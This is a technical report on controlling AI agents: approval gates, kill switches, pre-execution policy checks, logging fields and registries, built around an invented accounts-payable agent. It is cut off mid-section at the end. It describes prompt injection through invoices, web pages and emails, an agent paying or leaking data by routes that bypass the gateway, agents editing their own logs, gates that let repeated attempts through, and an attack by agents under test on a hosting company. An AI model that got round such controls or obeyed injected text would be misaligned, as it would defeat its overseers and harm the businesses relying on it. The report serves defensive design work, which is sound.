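# Controlling AI agents: approval gates, kill switches and rules on who may build them

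## What an agent is, and how a control differs from monitoring

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is any function that the software makes available to the model, such as a database search, a computer command or a bank transfer. An agent connected to banking software can send a mistaken payment, which a chatbot that only writes text cannot do.

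Companies that run agents usually monitor them by keeping a trace, the time-ordered record of one run with its inputs, tool calls, results and the identities behind them. A control changes what the agent can do next by refusing an action, holding it back, ending the run or taking away the agent's access. A company can have excellent traces and no controls. One reason for the present interest in the difference is the July 2026 attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face by agents under test at OpenAI.

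### The working cycle

The model inside an agent produces only text and structured data, and other software does the acting. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle:

1. The developer's application sends the model a task, together with a list of tools and the form that the arguments of each must take.
2. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request naming a tool and its arguments.
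3. The application reads the request and runs the operation.
4. The application sends the result back with the conversation so far, and the model produces its next answer or tool call.

The cycle repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." Spring AI's *ChatModel Tool Calling* describes a lower-level interface in which the framework likewise hands the model's tool requests back to the developer's program and executes none of them.

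Between steps 2 and 3, the proposed action exists only as data, so a program can check it against a rule and block it before anything outside the agent changes. An enforcement point is a place in the software where an action can be refused before it takes effect. It is usually between the request and its execution, but the receiving system can provide another. For example, a bank can decline a transfer.

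With web search, web fetching and code execution, the customer usually cannot refuse an individual call. Anthropic runs these tools on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the customer's application receives the response. The customer can choose beforehand whether to enable each tool and can read afterwards what happened.

The rest of this report uses the invented example of a company whose accounts agent reads invoices, matches them with orders and pays suppliers. The agent makes 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day, which is 250 an hour, or about one every 14 seconds. It can pay up to €5,000 on its own, and a person must approve anything larger. This limit applies to each payment but not to the total, so 2,000 payments at the limit would come to €10 million in a day.

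### Seeing an action and being able to refuse it

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, separates two kinds of event that a monitoring program can receive. An observation event reports activity and holds nothing back. A decision event comes before an operation, and the software holds the operation until the monitors have responded. A program that is notified of a payment before it goes out still cannot stop it if the software forwards the payment without waiting for a reply. The distinction is older than AI agents, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) traces the separation of controllable from merely observable actions to work by Basin and colleagues in 2013.

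Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users attach their own small programs, called hooks, to points in its cycle, including before and after a tool runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that returns the code for a blocking error before the tool runs blocks the call. After the tool has run, the same code only passes an error message to the model, with the remark "tool already ran". A hook that finishes normally and reports nothing does not approve the call, which still goes through the ordinary permission checks. Under the 2025 documentation, a hook that ended with any other error code produced a message for the user while execution continued, so a checking program that crashed with an ordinary error code let the action through.

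What would it take for refusal to be a guarantee? Ferrando gives a short proof with its conditions. Write *u* for the sequence of payments already made, *x* for the payment now proposed and *L* for the set of payment sequences that the company accepts. The gate releases *x* only if *ux*, the old sequence with the new payment added, belongs to *L*. A day with no payments is acceptable, a refused payment leaves *u* as it was, and a released payment keeps the sequence inside *L*. By induction the company never leaves *L*. The argument holds only if

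- every payment passes through the gate;
- the software checks and releases payments one at a time, so that the gate works from the true history;
- a mandatory check rejects every payment that would leave *L*, and the software waits for its answer;
- a rejection, or a failure of the check, really does keep the payment from going out.

Each condition is easy to break. Suppose the company also limits payments to each supplier to €8,000 a day, and the agent proposes two payments of €4,500 to the same supplier at the same moment. If the gate checks both against a running total of zero, both pass and the supplier receives €9,000. An employee who gives the agent a second route to the bank that bypasses the gate breaks the first condition without changing any rule.

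Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects, so a refused payment still belongs in the audit history even though no money moved. A monitor that treats any forbidden attempt as a permanent violation will reject everything afterwards, including valid payments. A company may want this after a serious breach, but it should make that choice deliberately.

### Three kinds of control

Some controls prevent a single action. The simplest is a policy, a machine-readable rule that specifies which actions are allowed, refused or referred to someone, such as the €5,000 limit. An approval gate is an enforcement point where the action waits until a person or an automated reviewer, a second model separate from the agent, approves it. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, also uses a €5,000 threshold for a procurement agent as an illustration, and gives a test for when a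 rule suits this kind of control. The software must be able to observe the event before execution, the rule must be definite enough to apply, the business must be able to tolerate the interruption, and a later review must come too late to help. "Purchases above €5,000 require approval" meets the test. Koch's other example, that supplier rankings should stay fair and contestable, does not, and he leaves it to design, periodic audit and human review of exceptions.

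Other controls interrupt a run, and they are needed because a run can go wrong even when every step looks acceptable. If the accounts agent sends 40 payments of €4,900 to one supplier in an hour, each payment passes the amount rule, but the company has paid out €196,000. A circuit breaker automatically restricts or pauses the agent when a measured quantity, such as the hourly total per supplier, crosses a threshold. A kill switch lets an authorised person or system end the agent's activity and prevent its restart. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives pseudocode for a monitoring loop that adds each observed event to a trace, tests the trace against every safety property, and pauses, rolls back or escalates if it finds a violation. Because the loop checks events after they occur, a pause can prevent the agent's next action, but the company still has to repair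 the effects of the last one.

The remaining kind of control applies before an agent runs and limits which agents exist and what they can reach. The organisation decides who may be a maker (a person who creates an agent, often an employee who is not a programmer), which agents enter its agent registry, and which systems each agent can log into. The registry records each agent's owner, permissions and status. These limits also make the other controls easier to apply. Koch argues that filtering at run time usually cannot make a badly scoped agent with broad access safe, and that a list of approved vendors is far easier to enforce on an agent that has only procurement tools and limited credentials.

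All of this depends on agent identity, which means giving each agent its own account, just as each employee has their own login. If the accounts agent logs in with the finance manager's password, the bank's records attribute every payment to the manager, and blocking the account locks the manager out too. If the agent has its own account, the company can attribute its actions to it and withdraw its access without affecting anyone else. The company can then also enforce a registry by denying access to any agent that is not on it, as six national cyber agencies recommend in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only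 as long as a task.

### Why an alert alone is not a control

A dashboard that turns red is a form of monitoring, though many companies would call it a control. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) describes tools that collect logs, traces and metrics as "inherently retrospective", because they gather data for later inspection and do not directly influence the agent while it runs. Adding an alert does not change this by itself. If the accounts agent triggers a warning at 12:05 and the one clerk who reads warnings is at lunch until 13:05, the agent makes another 250 payments, as it would have done without the warning.

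An alert becomes part of a control when a person or program with the power to stop the agent has to answer it, and when something definite happens if no answer comes. Suppose the payment software pauses the agent once a warning has gone unanswered for ten minutes. The agent can then make at most about 42 more payments while the clerk is at lunch. This default matters more than the wording of the alert or the number of people who receive it. Ferrando calls the two possible defaults fail-open, where the operation proceeds without a usable verdict, and fail-closed, where the software falls back on prevention. An alert that nobody has to answer is fail-open until someone looks at it.

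Monitoring is still useful, because an auditor who must establish whether a payment complied with policy, and who was responsible, needs a record whether or not anything stopped the payment. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a check before execution is a good source of records, since the software can write down the request, the rule it applied and the outcome in one place.

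### From record to restart

There are six steps between an agent's action and a safe return to work: record, judge, decide, enforce, recover and restart. A single wrong payment can illustrate all six.

At 10:00 the accounts agent reads an invoice for €4,800 that appears to come from a regular supplier. It is actually from a fraudster and gives a new bank account number. The agent proposes the payment. The software *records* the proposal with the agent's identity, the time, the supplier, the amount, the account number and the email it came from. A program *judges* the proposal against the only policy in force, a €5,000 threshold, and finds that the amount is below it. The software *decides* to allow the payment and releases the money, so the company pays a fraudster even though every part of the system worked as designed.

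At 10:20 a second program, which compares completed payments with the supplier file, finds that the account number does not match. This new judgment is only that something is wrong. Companies do well to keep it separate from the decision about what to do. Ferrando does this with monitors that return verdicts such as permit, reject or inconclusive, and a policy that determines the reaction. Here the company's policy is to pause the agent and call the accounts supervisor. To *enforce* the pause, the payment software stops forwarding the agent's tool calls. About 83 more payments have gone out since 10:00.

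To *recover*, the supervisor asks the bank to recall the €4,800, searches the trace for other payments to unfamiliar accounts and corrects the books. The bank may not get the money back. *Restart* is a separate decision. If the supervisor only lifts the pause, the agent will pay the next forged invoice too. Before letting the agent resume, the company therefore adds a rule that the account number must match the supplier file and tests the rule on the original forged invoice.

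If the comparison with the supplier file comes before the payment instead, the program finds the same mismatch in the same data, but at 10:00, while the software is still holding the request. The money isn't sent, the only recovery needed is a telephone call to the real supplier, and the other payments continue. The agent can keep working too. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) sets out a design in which the monitor suspends the tool call and works out what state it would lead to. If the call is refused, the monitor discards that state and returns structured feedback to the agent, which can then try something else. The gate has to check that next attempt as well.

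### Two ways for a control to be wrong

A control's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other.

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run, blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. It also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, a measured false-negative rate of zero. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for an agent that pays one invoice every 14 seconds. The true false-negative rate may be higher than zero. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, the result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and real attackers may use methods that the set doesn't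 include. The harmless calls were database queries, file reads, web requests and text processing, so the false-positive rate for payments may differ.

If it did carry over, and 2 of the day's 2,000 payments were wrong, the control would stop about 24 good payments along with the 2 bad ones. Someone would have to review all 26, which would take a little over two hours at five minutes each.

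## What monitoring must record before a control can act on it

Each kind of control needs particular facts in the record, and some of them are easy to leave out. For example, a program caught a forged invoice by comparing the account number on the payment with the one in the supplier file. If the payment software had recorded only the supplier's name and the amount, the payment would have looked like any other.

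### The fields of a usable record

Here is a record of the €4,800 payment that would be enough for the controls introduced so far.

| Field | Entry | What a control can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | accounts agent, version 12 | withdraw this agent's access and nobody else's |
| Person it acts for | accounts supervisor | refuse what that person may not do; know whom to call |
| Run and parent agent | run 417, no parent | end a run together with any agents it started |
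| Tool and arguments | send payment, €4,800, invoice 2231 | apply the €5,000 limit |
| Target | regular supplier, account ending 7731 | compare with the supplier file; add up payments per supplier |
| Source of the account number | email received at 09:52 | refuse account numbers that come only from an email |
| Time | 10:00:04 | calculate hourly totals; let old approvals expire |
| Approval | none, amount below €5,000 | hold the payment until a valid approval exists |
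| Result | paid, with the bank's reference number | recall the money; correct the totals |

The software has to write the record in two steps, entering the proposal before the payment is released and the result after the bank answers. A single entry at the end is enough for an auditor, but a gate needs the proposal earlier because it has to act before release. To enforce a daily limit, the gate also has to count payments that are still under way.

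If an approval field contains only "yes", the agent could reuse the approval for a different payment. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) propose tying each approval to the exact payee and amount. Their proposed record has twelve fields, including an approval number, the source of the data, and the state of the affected system before and after the action. They argue that recording these fields adds little overhead, since the agent's software already has them all when it calls a tool.

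### Rules without the facts they need

To show what happens to rules when these fields are missing, Kekatos and colleagues in the same study replayed recorded agent runs from published security tests through MonPoly, an existing program that checks a sequence of events against formal rules. The runs from one test, AgentDojo, include prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Another test, STAC, contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting data, sending money or sending information outside.

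The rules flagged 347 of the STAC attacks (71.8%). On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, so a gate using them would have interrupted most legitimate runs.

The high false-positive rate comes mainly from the data. No AgentDojo run contains an approval, so a rule requiring approval before payment flags any payment. As the researchers acknowledge, a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. None of the recorded runs has real timestamps either, so they can't be used to test whether an approval was recent enough. The researchers had to write their own logs to show that a 24-hour rule would allow a data export 12 hours after consent and flag the same export after 48 hours.

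Knowing the recipient helped reduce false alarms. A narrower rule flagged a payment only if the recipient's account number had never appeared earlier in the account data, as either sender or recipient. Compared with the general payment rule on its own, it reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. That sample is small, but across 700 harmless banking runs with various models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms.

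An approval field would not have solved the rest in AgentDojo, because the user writes one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues compared AgentDojo with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask before changing a booking or an order. Users in τ-bench gave explicit permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%). A company that wants to enforce approvals therefore needs both a point where the agent stops and asks and a field to record the answer.

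### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, so that one company's tools can read another's records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (a "span" is the record of one operation) gives agreed names to the fields for creating and invoking a generative AI agent. These include the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the model and the amount of text processed. The fields listed for invoking an agent do not include an approval or the person the agent is acting for, so a company that needs to record these has to add its own fields.

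OpenTelemetry's field names for AI are not final. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, one of which replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. In June 2026 the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that on 21 August the conventions were still marked "Development" and had no official release there.

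A renamed field is a nuisance when it leaves a dashboard chart blank, but it can be dangerous in a control. Suppose a rule blocks requests to one AI provider by looking for the provider's name under `gen_ai.system`. If an update moves the name to the new field, the rule no longer finds it and lets the requests through. Wang recommends pinning the version in use and testing the fields the software actually produces, which seems the minimum for any control that blocks actions.

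Someone also has to write separate code for each agent framework to produce the records. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents do much of this work. A tool checks the resulting records against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code.

### Three places to collect the data

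A company can collect data inside the agent's framework (the software that runs the working cycle), at a gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through, or in the operating system.

| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's framework | tool, arguments, session and earlier steps | what the agent's code does without a tool call, and what background programs do later | yes, before a tool runs |
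| Gateway | content of each tool call sent through it | local tools and direct connections that go around it | yes, for calls sent through it |
| Operating system | files opened, programs started, network connections | the purpose of an action, and the tool call or person behind it | yes, if the program is built to enforce rules |

A gateway is attractive because one installation can serve many agents. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product that logs each tool call passing through it, including the identity used and a status such as "denied by policy". Wang points out that a gateway alone does not give a complete trace, because planning and tool calls inside the application never pass through it.

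The operating system sees more of what happens but less of why. A record that a program opened a file does not show whether an employee wanted it opened. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, tried to recover the reason by combining two streams of data. Their program uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads the agent's exchanges with the model at the encryption library, where the text is still legible, and it records programs starting, files opening and network connections. It then links the streams in three ways:

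- it follows which program started which;
- it looks for system events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response;
- it matches file names, web addresses and commands in the response with those in the events.

A second AI model reads the combined trace and looks for suspicious behaviour. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a programming agent to send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly reported a likely attack. But AgentSight only observes, and the file had already been sent by the time the trace was analysed. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by between 0.4% and 4.9%. The evidence on security is more limited, since Zheng and colleagues report only one attack of this kind and no false-positive rate.

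Collection at this level is becoming easier. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF tool, which records the activity of Linux applications in general without changes to their source code.

### How many actions the controls check

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, tested how much of an agent's activity different controls check. They listed 15 paths by which an agent can have an effect, such as calling a tool over the network, writing a file directly, or scheduling a job for the computer to run later. They then compared eight arrangements, from no control to a control in the kernel.

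By one analysis, a basic gateway checks only one of the 15 paths, permission checks in the framework cover five, and a control in the kernel could cover 13. Five paths, including direct file writing and background programs, are not covered by any arrangement outside the kernel.

Toyoda and colleagues then tested part of this analysis on working systems. They used two agent frameworks, Pi and OpenClaw, with controls that included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the open-source agentgateway and ActPlane, which works in the kernel. A script ran the same 15 actions on each system, with no AI model involved, while a separate kernel sensor recorded what happened. They compared the control's log with the sensor's to tell whether the control had checked an action, the action had bypassed the control, or something else, such as a network block, had stopped the action.

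Framework checks and a gateway, used together, checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane checked seven of those eight, missing only one type of network message. It missed all seven tool calls because a kernel control covers only the operations for which it has a hook. These results suggest that the two approaches together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though the researchers did not run that combination.

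For the accounts agent, the important case is a direct connection to the bank. If the agent can run its own code and has the bank credentials, it can send a payment without the payment tool, and the gateway's log will show nothing unusual. Ferrando's proof depends on every payment passing through the gate, and these results suggest a company should test that assumption. Closing a route the agent does not need is simpler than monitoring it, and when the researchers blocked network connections that bypassed the gateway, the block prevented both direct network actions in the test.

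The measurements cover only whether a control examined an action, so a "checked" action may still have been wrongly allowed. The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the path figures come from analysis rather than tests. The researchers drew up the list of paths with the help of two AI models, and it may be incomplete.

### Keeping the agent away from its own log

If the accounts agent can edit the log, it can defeat any control that relies on the log. It could delete a payment from the hourly total or add an approval that nobody gave. An instruction hidden in an invoice or a badly worded request to free up disk space could be enough to cause such edits, even if the agent isn't malicious.

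Software outside the agent should therefore write the log, using an account that the agent cannot log into and storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. US banks also keep logs separate from agents. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which exposes later tampering but can't show whether an entry was false when it was written. So if the agent writes "the supervisor approved this", the log should record that as the agent's claim, and the approval itself has to come from the approval software.

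Some controls need similar checking. When a control reported that it had denied an action, Toyoda and colleagues accepted the report in their tests only if the kernel sensor found no sign that the action had happened.

A protected log can still contain text that an attacker supplied. Kekatos and colleagues tested this on their rule about known payees by adding one line to the recorded data that listed the attacker's account in the format of a normal account entry. The rule then accepted the account as known in 94% of the 403 banking runs it had flagged before. They changed the rule to accept an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked against the new version, which caught as many attacks as before and raised no more false alarms. The change would not help if the attacker controlled the lookup tool or could forge a matching lookup.

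The weak and strong versions of the rule gave identical results on ordinary data, so a company that tested them only on its own past payments would have had no reason to prefer the safer one.

### Delay, sampling and gaps

If records take five minutes to reach the circuit breaker, the accounts agent makes about 21 more payments before the breaker can react to the first bad one. For some attacks, even a short delay is too long. In the GPT-4o runs, the rules of Kekatos and colleagues first fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%. Only a gate that holds the call can prevent the harm in that 17.7%.

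Sampling, which means keeping only some of the records, can also prevent a control from acting. Snowflake, which sells a storage product for such data, reports that teams often sample or discard agent records to save money. In the earlier case, an agent made 40 payments of €4,900 to one supplier in an hour. If the software kept a random tenth of payment records, a circuit breaker set to pause the agent when the hourly total passes €50,000 would count only about four of those payments, or €19,600. It would pause the agent only if at least 11 payments were recorded, which would happen about once in 700 such hours.

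If monitoring records only one payment in ten, multiplying the recorded total by ten gives the right total on average but creates false alarms. Two legitimate payments of €4,900 that both happen to be in the sample would count as €98,000 and pause the agent. Keeping the short fields of every payment is better, and space can be saved on long texts, such as complete emails and model responses, which most automatic limits never use.

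A control that fails open allows an action when a field is missing, which an attacker can exploit. Failing closed blocks the action and is safer, but if a company's software never records approvals, the control would block every payment that needs one, including those a supervisor had approved.

A field can also be recorded but misread. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by searching tool names for certain terms, including "ack". That term also matched tools for the messaging service Slack, so the program counted some unrelated actions as approvals. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

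### The privacy of employees' prompts

An employee might ask the accounts agent to pay their expenses early because of a hospital bill. If the company records the whole prompt, its payment log will contain information about the employee's health. OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts and responses optional, and warns that they are "likely to contain sensitive information including user/PII data" (PII is personally identifiable information).

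Most of the controls in this section do not need the employee's words. The payment limit needs an amount, the supplier check needs an account number, and the source field needs only a reference to the email. An investigator looking into a prompt injection needs the text, because it contains the hidden instruction. A company can therefore store the texts separately, delete them sooner and let fewer people read them. Snowflake, for example, limits access to stored prompts by the user's role. Wang advises companies to decide what to capture, how long to keep it and who can retrieve it before they turn on content recording.

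Privacy filters can interfere with controls. If a filter hides all account numbers before the supplier check runs, the check has nothing to compare, so the filter has to run after the check. Collection in the operating system needs particular care because a tool such as AgentSight reads prompts at the encryption library and can record them even when an application setting leaves them out of the ordinary log.

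## Rules that check each action before it runs

Once the record contains the right facts, a program can use them to decide what happens to each action an agent proposes. Checking the €5,000 payment limit requires only the amount, but many useful rules also depend on what the agent has already done and whom it is working for.

### The decision as a function

The check can be written as a function:

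*d*(*a*, *h*, *i*) → allow, refuse, modify, ask or stop

Here *a* is the proposed action with its arguments, *h* is the history of earlier events, and *i* is the identity of the agent and the person it acts for. For a payment, the five results mean:

- **allow:** the payment software sends the money;
- **refuse:** the software keeps the money, tells the agent why, and lets it carry on working;
- **modify:** the software changes the request before carrying it out, for example by adding the bank password itself so that the agent never holds it;
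- **ask:** the software holds the payment until a person or a second model answers;
- **stop:** the software ends the run.

The function that checks each action needs the history of earlier actions because a payment of €4,800 may be fine at 10:00 but exceed a daily limit at 16:00, after other payments have gone through. It also needs the agent's identity because the same payment would be wrong coming from an agent that only books travel.

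Several rules can apply to one action, and they may conflict. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitoring program in which a refusal overrides any permission. For example, if one rule allows payments under €5,000 but another refuses a payment because of the account number, the payment is refused. If no rule allows or refuses an action, FORGE applies a default chosen by the company.

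In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) use the same principle. They used proof-checking software to prove that adding a permissive rule to a policy never cancels an existing refusal, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. This helps when several departments write rules, because a new permission from one department cannot allow an action that another has forbidden.

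### What enforcement requires

Ferrando's proof assumed that every payment passes through the gate and that a failed check blocks the payment. The agent must also be unable to alter the check or its rules. Complete coverage and protection from tampering are requirements of the "reference monitor", a computer security design that FORGE and Tether both trace to a 1972 study for the US Air Force.

Palumbo and colleagues add that the facts supplied to the rules must be true. If they are, and coverage is complete, FORGE never releases an action that its policy forbids. Complete coverage is hard to achieve in practice, because FORGE checks tool calls and web requests made through the software libraries it knows, but an agent's code can open a raw network connection that FORGE does not check. Toyoda and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their tests, where framework checks and a gateway together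 examined only seven of 15 actions.

Several recent systems let the action through when the check fails or has already objected:

- Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, allow the action if the checking program crashes, so that faulty checks do not block good work.
- Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, remove the first unauthorised change that an agent attempts after each message from the user. The gate then switches off until the next message, so an agent that immediately repeats the attempt succeeds.
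- *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which sends a suspect change back to the agent at most twice. An agent that proposed the same forged payment three times in a row would get the third one through.

The results below show that these designs often make an agent more accurate, but a company should not rely on them to prevent a payment that must never happen.

### How an AgentSpec rule works

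AgentSpec is a small language for writing such rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce it with an agent that a user has asked to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might pick a different Bob. The rule reads:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The *trigger* specifies the event that activates the rule. AgentSpec intercepts the function that LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, uses to carry out the agent's next step. When that step is a transfer, AgentSpec holds it and looks up the rule. Rules can also start when the agent's surroundings change or when the agent finishes its task.

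The *check* is a condition. `is_to_family_member` is an ordinary function that returns true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". If a rule lists several conditions, it takes effect only when all of them are met. Most of the work is in writing the function and getting the reliable list of family members it needs.

The *enforce* line sets the response. Here AgentSpec asks the user, sends the money if the user agrees, and otherwise ends the task. A rule can also stop the agent outright, run a predefined action, or have the agent's own model plan something else.

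Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on programming agents, household robots and self-driving cars. In the programming test, they gave an agent risky instructions and wrote rules based on the test's descriptions of the risks. The agent never wrote the requested flaw in two of the risk categories. In the other categories, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs it tried to run (91%), but the researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. For the household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, while its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

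### Cedar, Rego and the need for memory

Companies already write access rules in general languages such as Cedar, from Amazon, and Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that other software can consult for decisions. According to Palumbo and colleagues, such systems suit decisions that depend on identity, group membership and the properties of the thing requested. "The accounts agent may send payments of up to €5,000" is a rule of this kind.

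The difficulty is history. Sistla and colleagues class Cedar as stateless, which means that it judges each request separately. They give an example with three commands:

1. The agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website.
2. It copies the company's confidential inventory into the report file.
3. It uploads the report again.

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule that checks only the command must either block the harmless upload or allow the inventory to leak.

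A company can work around this by having other software record what happened and supply the result as a fact. For a daily payment limit, that fact is the total so far, which the Cedar or Rego rule can compare with the limit without any memory of its own. For the inventory, the other software would have to follow the data through every copy, which is most of the difficulty. The rule would look simple, but its accuracy would depend on that tracking.

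### A rule for changed bank accounts

After the forged invoice, the company in the running example added a rule that the account number on a payment must match the supplier file. A fraudster can get round it by persuading someone to change the file. The company therefore also refuses payments to an account changed in the last 24 hours, unless a second person has confirmed the change:

```
before send_payment(supplier, account, amount):

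    change = newest account change for this supplier
    if change cannot be read:
        refuse "change log unavailable"
    if account is not change.new_account:
        refuse "account is not in the supplier file"

    confirmed = the log holds a confirmation of this change
                by an employee other than change.employee

    if change is less than 24 hours old and not confirmed:
        refuse "a second person must confirm the new account"

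    otherwise: no objection
```

The last line reads "no objection" because the €5,000 limit and any other rules still apply. The log records a supplier's first account number as a change, so new suppliers are covered too. If an agent edits the supplier file, the log must include the name of the employee it was acting for. Otherwise that employee could have the agent make the change and then confirm it alone.

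Here is the rule at work on a short trace:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:55 | After an email request, a clerk replaces a supplier's account number | logged as a change |
| Monday 10:00 | Agent proposes €4,800 to the new account | refuse: changed 5 minutes ago, unconfirmed |
| Monday 10:01 | Agent proposes €1,200 to a supplier whose account last changed in 2023 | no objection |
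| Monday 10:10 | The same clerk confirms the change | logged as a confirmation |
| Monday 10:11 | Agent proposes the €4,800 again | refuse: the clerk confirmed their own change |
| Tuesday 10:00 | Agent proposes the €4,800 a third time | no objection: the change is over 24 hours old |

The fraudster gets the money on Tuesday even though the program has followed the rule exactly, because the rule only delays payment to an unconfirmed account. The delay helps if someone uses it to telephone the supplier, so the first refusal should also alert a person. A safer version drops the 24-hour condition and refuses payment until a second person confirms the account. Since suppliers change banks far less often than they send invoices, the extra work is probably small. Running even a six-line trace before using a rule can expose this kind of mistake.

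FORGE's rule language has no built-in notion of time, so a programmer would have to handle the 24-hour comparison separately. The rule language of MonPoly, the program Kekatos and colleagues used, can express time limits directly.

### Following data through several steps

FORGE is better suited to questions about where data came from. It keeps a graph of events, such as messages, tool calls and results, and draws a link from each event to the later events that it may have influenced. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. Palumbo and colleagues use the example of an agent that summarises a supplier's document and emails the summary. Hidden text in the document tells the agent to send internal data to an outsider. In words, their policy is:

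- an event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event;
- an event carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret;
- refuse any email to an outsider that is both tainted and carries a secret.

The definitions of "tainted" and "carries a secret" refer to themselves, so the policy works however many steps lie between the document and the email. In a small test with five attacks, an agent that had only a written instruction not to leak data leaked it every time. With FORGE, the agent never leaked data and still completed all five harmless tasks.

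The same graph can cover several agents. In a drug-safety system with five specialised agents, the policy required each new session of one agent to get its own approval from a supervisor before querying a US government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

In a larger trial on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection test described earlier, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs against an unprotected agent that was reminded of the user's request after each set of tool results. FORGE's policy on the origin of data reduced this to 0.9%, but the agent's success on harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A much simpler defence, in which a model chose the permitted tools based on the user's request, let 3.1% of attacks through and kept success at 73.4%. FORGE's advantage of roughly two percentage points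 in blocking attacks may well be worth the lost work for an agent that handles money, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

Tether takes a similar approach to agents that type commands into a computer, where the text of a command may reveal little about what it will do. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and records the calls it makes to the operating system. From these records it infers simple actions such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. It then makes the changes permanent or discards them.

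Each file has a label, and copying passes the label on. In the earlier example, the copy command marks the status report as sensitive, so Tether refuses the second upload. It would also refuse the upload if the agent first passed the inventory through several temporary files. Labels work well against attacks built from harmless-looking steps when the harm depends on where the data ends up. To catch harm that builds up over many actions, such as small payments to one supplier, the rule needs a running sum instead.

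Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two tests of programming and system-administration agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). A model acting as a reviewer caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. Most of Tether's false alarms came from agents editing protected system files when the task had not called for it. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the computer, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents.

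The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether can trace fully. It excludes runs with background programs or database queries, which Tether can block but not yet analyse, and attacks that consist entirely of content, such as a harmful change to a file the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of runs in one test and 22.1% in the other need something that can read and understand the content. They also refined the policy by trying drafts on runs from the same tests, so the false-positive rate on unfamiliar work may be higher.

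### Rules for a whole procedure

Some company policies govern the order of steps more than any single action. A telecoms support agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and verify the result before changing anything in the account. A gate on account changes would not detect an agent that skipped the diagnosis and gave up.

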